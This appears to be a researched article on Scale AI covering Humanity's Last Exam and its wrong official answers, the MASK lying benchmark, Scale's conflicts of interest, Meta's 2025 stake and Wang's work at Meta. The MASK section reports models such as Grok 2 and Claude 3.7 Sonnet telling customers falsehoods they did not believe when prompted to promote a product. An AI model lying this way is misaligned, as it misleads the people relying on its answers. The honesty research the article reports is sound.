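By 2024 leading models were scoring about 90% on popular tests of academic knowledge, which made them hard to tell apart. Scale and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, set out to build a much harder test. They offered $500,000 in prizes and invited specialists around the world to submit questions with a single, checkable answer that a web search wouldn't quickly find.

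Software first gave each question to several leading models. A question with a written answer passed only if all of them got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse than random guessing. People made more than 70,000 attempts at writing questions that would pass, and about 13,000 did. Reviewers with advanced degrees then scored and improved these questions, and organisers and other experts chose the final set. The finished exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from translating ancient inscriptions to the anatomy of hummingbirds.

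When the exam came out in January 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.3% and its o1 model 9.1%. The makers had removed questions that such models could answer, which partly explains the low scores. The models' high confidence in their wrong answers was more surprising.

The same filter let in questions with wrong official answers. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models answer 90% of the sound questions correctly. Only 95 sound questions survive, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to about 34%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, but they did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

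In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, and it is probably not a gas.

In response, the exam's makers had experts review the disputed subjects again. These experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, and a wider review found a rate of about 15% for the whole public exam. The makers said other well-known tests had similar rates and promised continuing corrections. Both figures are lower than FutureHouse's but still show a serious problem.

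That problem grows as models improve. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without outside tools in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since. If 15% of the answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%, and a gap of a few points between two models near that level would mean little.

### MASK

In March 2025, the same two organisations released MASK, which tests whether a model will lie. Earlier tests of honesty mostly checked whether a model's statements were true, which mixes up lying with being mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) separates the two by asking a model about the same fact under different conditions.

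If a regulator had withdrawn a medicine, for instance, the researchers would first ask the model neutrally, and in several ways, whether the medicine was still on sale. If the model's answers agreed, the researchers would treat them as its belief. They would then give the model a reason to lie, perhaps by telling it to promote the medicine and having a customer ask the same question.

The test measures honesty by comparing what the model tells the customer with what it believes, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. A model that tells the customer the medicine is available is lying if it believes the medicine has gone, but honest and mistaken if it wrongly believes the medicine is available.

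The researchers tested 30 models on more than 1,000 such cases. Grok 2, from Elon Musk's xAI, lied in more than 60% of them, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in about a quarter. Larger models had more factual knowledge but were no more honest.

Many of the prompts give the model a role, so it is reasonable to object to calling all of this lying, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying. But the customer in the example doesn't know that anyone is acting. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, it usually said that it had.

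### Can Scale judge its own customers?

Scale sells training data to companies whose models it ranks, and Meta, which owns 49% of Scale, also makes models. Meta's shares carry no votes, so they give it no formal power over the rankings. Scale still has a reason to keep its large customers and Meta happy.

Scale can also profit from finding faults in AI models. In April 2025 it released Scale Evaluation, a product that finds a model's weaknesses and identifies where more training data, which Scale sells, would help. In its Pentagon work, Scale writes tests for military language models and also sells Donovan, which runs on them.

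Scale keeps its test questions private to prevent cheating, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers, where the developer could save them. Scale therefore includes a model in a ranking only if its developer has not seen those questions before.

Neither safeguard covers Scale's own decisions about which skills to test, how to grade the answers and when to add a model. Scale's staff also know what the private tests contain, and the company sells training data on the same subjects. Even if nobody leaks a question, a customer could end up buying data that closely resembles the tests.

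Keeping a test's questions private also prevents outsiders from checking the answers or Scale's scores. Most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, so FutureHouse could find wrong answers in it, and anyone can run a model on the questions and compare the result with Scale's. There is no public evidence that Scale has changed a score to help Meta or a customer, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell if it did so on a private test.

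In March 2026 Scale expanded SEAL into Scale Labs, which also studies how AI agents behave in real workplaces. Its new tests include SWE-Atlas, for agents that work on software, and Voice Showdown, for models that talk. An outside group could check Scale's grading if it held its own copy of the private questions and reran a sample of the models, though Scale would still have chosen what to test.

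## What Meta bought in 2025, what investors received and what followed

Meta had bought training data from Scale since 2019 and had joined its 2024 funding round. On 12 June 2025 the companies announced a far larger deal, in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake, valuing Scale at more than $29 billion. Wang left to work on what Meta calls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but remained chairman of Scale's board.

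### The terms of the deal

Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, negotiated on and off through May. Goldman and Garfinkle (2025), in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet*, report that the talks began with a proposed $5 billion investment. Wang said he would leave only if Scale's investors got a worthwhile payout straight away.

The Information reported shortly before the deal closed that Meta's cash would go to Scale's existing shareholders, who would also keep their shares. Scale's owners received the cash and still held 51% of the company, whereas in a normal funding round the company keeps the money, and in a normal sale the owners give up their shares.

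Meta also agreed to buy at least $500 million of data from Scale every year for five years, according to Goldman and Garfinkle's source. Another clause gives Wang a reason to stay at Meta. If he leaves, each of Meta's Scale shares converts into 1.5 shares. For every 100 Scale shares now, Meta would then hold 73.5 out of 124.5, which would raise its stake from 49% to 59%. The other shareholders' combined stake, which includes Wang's, would shrink from 51% to 41%. It isn't clear whether the converted shares would carry votes. If they did, his departure could give Meta control of Scale.

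US companies usually have to notify regulators and wait before buying a large block of voting shares. The Scale shares Meta bought carried no votes, so the deal probably avoided that step, although regulators can still challenge a purchase after it closes. Meta had good reason to avoid a long review, because the Federal Trade Commission was awaiting a ruling in its case to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

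Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) compared the arrangement with two earlier ones. Microsoft had hired Mustafa Suleyman and some of his colleagues from the chatbot company Inflection AI, and Google had hired key people from Character.AI and licensed its technology. In both cases the start-up's investors got money and the start-up carried on without its leaders. Meta took few people for the price. About ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with Wang, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

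### Why Meta wanted Wang

Meta's AI work was in trouble that spring. Llama 4, its latest freely downloadable language model, was poorly received when it was released in April 2025. Critics accused Meta of inflating the model's test results, which the company denied. Eleven of the 14 original Llama authors had already left for competitors. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* adds that Joelle Pineau, who had led AI research at Meta for eight years, also stepped down in April. Zuckerberg was looking at other companies too, including the AI search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

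*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises a podcast on which Zuckerberg and Wang told their side of the story. Zuckerberg messaged Wang in April to ask for advice, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. It recommended a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave other labs. The two men told this story in October 2026, just after a successful launch, so it may be tidier than what happened.

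Meta was already a Scale customer, and the deal obliges it to keep paying for data. Some people in the industry suspected that Meta wanted to secure Scale's data and deprive rivals of it, but that is a weak explanation for the price. Ryan Kolln, who runs the competing supplier Appen, was also sceptical, because AI developers benefit from using several suppliers with different specialities.

Meta was more plausibly attracted by Wang's knowledge of the other labs. The Star's *Scale AI’s Wang brings to Meta knowledge of what everyone else is* (2025) points out that most of the important AI companies had been his customers, although he was neither an academic nor the head of a leading model developer. He would have known what kinds of data they were ordering, which gives a fair idea of what they wanted their next models to do. He also had good contacts in Washington, where Zuckerberg was unpopular.

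Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang*, called the deal the world's most expensive "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to get staff. The price partly supports that description. It valued Scale at about 34 times its 2024 revenue, compared with about 25 times recurring revenue in 2019, and at double the valuation of the 2024 round. But that valuation was only about 17% above the $25 billion in Scale's recently announced tender offer, which lets shareholders sell some of their existing shares.

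### What investors received

Accel, which had backed Scale since 2017, expected more than $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Backer Accel Set for $2.5 Billion Windfall on Meta Deal* (2025). If Scale's shareholders split the cash in proportion to their shares, Accel owned at least 17% of the company. Lucy Guo, who had left Scale in 2018, received $750 million, Goldman and Garfinkle report. The Star put Wang's cash and equity at more than $5 billion.

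The Information listed Founders Fund among the biggest winners, alongside Accel, Index Ventures and Greenoaks, but gave no figure for its stake or payout. It also noted that Founders Fund, Accel and Tiger Global had been early investors in Facebook, so Zuckerberg had made money for all three twice. Thiel sat on Meta's board until 2022, three years before the deal.

To see how the returns worked, suppose someone invested $10 million in Scale in August 2019 at a post-money valuation of exactly $1 billion, then neither bought nor sold shares.

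| After the deal of | Share of Scale | Value on paper | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 1.00% | $10 million | None |
| December 2020 | 0.96% | $33 million | None |
| April 2021 | 0.91% | $67 million | None |
| May 2024 | 0.85% | $117 million | None |
| June 2025 | 0.43% | $126 million | $121 million |

The three later funding rounds dilute the holding from 1% to about 0.85%, if all the shares in them were new. The investor receives 0.85% of Meta's $14.3 billion, or about $121 million. That is 12 times the original investment in less than six years. Meta's stake cuts the holding to 0.43%, but at the price Meta paid, that is still worth slightly more than the cash.

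A real investor's result would differ. Shares that Scale issued to employees would have diluted the holding further, and any of Meta's money that Scale kept would have reduced the payout. The table also slightly overstates the dilution by treating the whole 2024 round as new shares. The paper value is much less certain than the cash, because Meta was paying for Wang as well as for the shares, and another buyer might offer much less for Scale without him.

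If Founders Fund invested the roughly $50 million that The Information expected in 2019, it would have received about $600 million in cash from that investment by the same calculation. The figure could well be lower, since Scale's 2019 valuation was somewhat above $1 billion. The firm also bought shares at much higher prices in 2021 and 2024. Those shares would have increased its payout but lowered its overall multiple.

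### Customers, layoffs and rival suppliers

An order for training data can reveal a lot about an AI developer's plans. If a lab asks for thousands of hard chemistry problems, for instance, its next model will probably be better at chemistry. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* lists unreleased model answers, safety data and grading rules among the things customers share with a supplier. After June 2025, Scale's other customers were sharing this material with a company whose chairman worked for a competitor.

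Within days, news outlets reported that Google and OpenAI both planned to leave Scale, according to Goldman and Garfinkle. Sacra says Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, more than a fifth of Scale's revenue the year before. That figure is best treated as rough, because Sacra also estimates that Scale had reached annualized revenue of $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with actual revenue of $870 million that year and less than $1 billion the next.

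Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, took over as interim chief executive and tried to reassure customers, writing that Scale would remain independent and would not favour any company's AI models. Meta's lack of votes gave the promise some support, but Wang remained chairman, which undermined it, and customers could not easily check what information he could see.

Gülen (2025) reports in *Scale AI cuts 14% after Meta poaches CEO* that Scale cut 14% of its staff, about 200 people, in July 2025 after losing major clients. Scale blamed overhiring and changes in the market, and said it was not profitable.

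Scale's rivals were ready to take on its customers' work. Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020, already had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as customers. It earned $1.2 billion in 2024 with no outside investors and had about 110 employees in 2025. Scale had therefore lost its lead before Meta invested, so the deal can't account for all of its problems. By July 2025 Surge was discussing its first outside investment, at a reported valuation of up to $25 billion. Mercor, another supplier of experts to train AI models, also grew fast, mainly by relying on the biggest AI companies, according to documents obtained by The Information.

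### Scale under new leadership

Scale's total revenue held up better than many had expected. The company told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million. Heath (2026) adds in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* that it signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter.

Meta's guaranteed purchases make it hard to tell how well Scale kept its other customers. At $500 million a year, the purchases would provide about half of Scale's revenue. Over five years they come to $2.5 billion, as much as Scale had earned in total by May 2026. Revenue rose by no more than $130 million in 2025, so if Meta increased its spending by more than that, sales to other customers fell.

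Droege moved investment from labelling towards building AI applications for large companies and governments. He was already describing this shift publicly in September 2025, with a focus on government work, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Forbes lists Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco among the corporate customers. Such companies have less to fear from Meta than Google or OpenAI do, since they aren't competing with it to build the best model.

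Forbes reported in May 2026 that Scale's staff saw Droege, the interim chief executive, as their long-term leader. Two months later the board gave the job to Francis deSouza, who started on 10 August 2026. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and had earlier run Illumina, a genomics company. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) presents his appointment as a sign that Scale now sees itself mainly as a seller of AI to businesses. Scale's applications business is on course to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO*.

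Scale is still in the training data business. In its announcement of the appointment, Scale AI (2026) called data one of its two core businesses and said, without naming them, that many of the major frontier labs still used it.

### Wang's record at Meta

At the end of June 2025 Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI teams as Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, described the change as a wager on money, talent and computing power. A Meta researcher had already told Goldman and Garfinkle that colleagues would not accept Wang as their leader, since he was a businessman without a strong record of work on AI models. 李 (2026), in *两次逆势下注，汪滔真能接扎克伯格的班？*, quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Wang had no research experience and didn't know how to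 do research.

The new lab did not release its first model, Muse Spark, until April 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta admitted the model had gaps in coding and in long tasks for AI agents. In *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, a June 2026 Financial Times article, Murphy called Muse Spark Meta's "most credible AI model yet" but found lingering doubts that Wang could close the gap with rivals. Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, in July.

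Wang's clearest success so far is the Muse app, a personal AI agent. In an interview published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), he described how Meta built it. In February 2026, he and his colleague Nat Friedman spent much of their free time with OpenClaw, an earlier personal agent that sometimes amazed them but often failed. Meta's team made a prototype within two weeks, then spent seven months making it reliable.

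Fewer than 200 people worked on the app and its model. They listed more than 100 things that a good personal agent should be able to do, and set a minimum standard for each. Many versions of the model passed about 80 of these tests and failed 20, which the team considered too many for a public launch. A specially trained Muse Spark 1.3 was the first version to pass them all.

Meta launched the app in the United States on 8 September 2026. It became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to Witman. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that the company considers among the best. Globes' *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal profile, credits Wang with bringing Meta back into the AI race but says he caused resentment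 among its staff.

It is too early to say whether Wang was worth the price. The app's popularity is good evidence that his team can make a product people want to try, but weaker evidence that they will keep using it or that Meta will make much money from it. Wang says Meta's apps reach 3.5 billion people a day, so 2.5 million downloads is a small start.

The $14.3 billion is also only about a tenth of the $130 billion to $145 billion that, according to Witman, Meta expects to spend on data centres and other long-term assets in 2026. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took Wang aside several times at the end of 2025 to warn him that the new model had to work, because failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

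### Founders Fund's later AI investments

Founders Fund has since backed larger AI funding rounds. In September 2025 it led a round of more than $400 million in Cognition, which makes AI agents that write software, at a valuation of $10.2 billion. In February 2026 it co-led, with several other investors, a $30 billion round in Anthropic, one of the rivals that Zuckerberg had hired Wang to catch up with.
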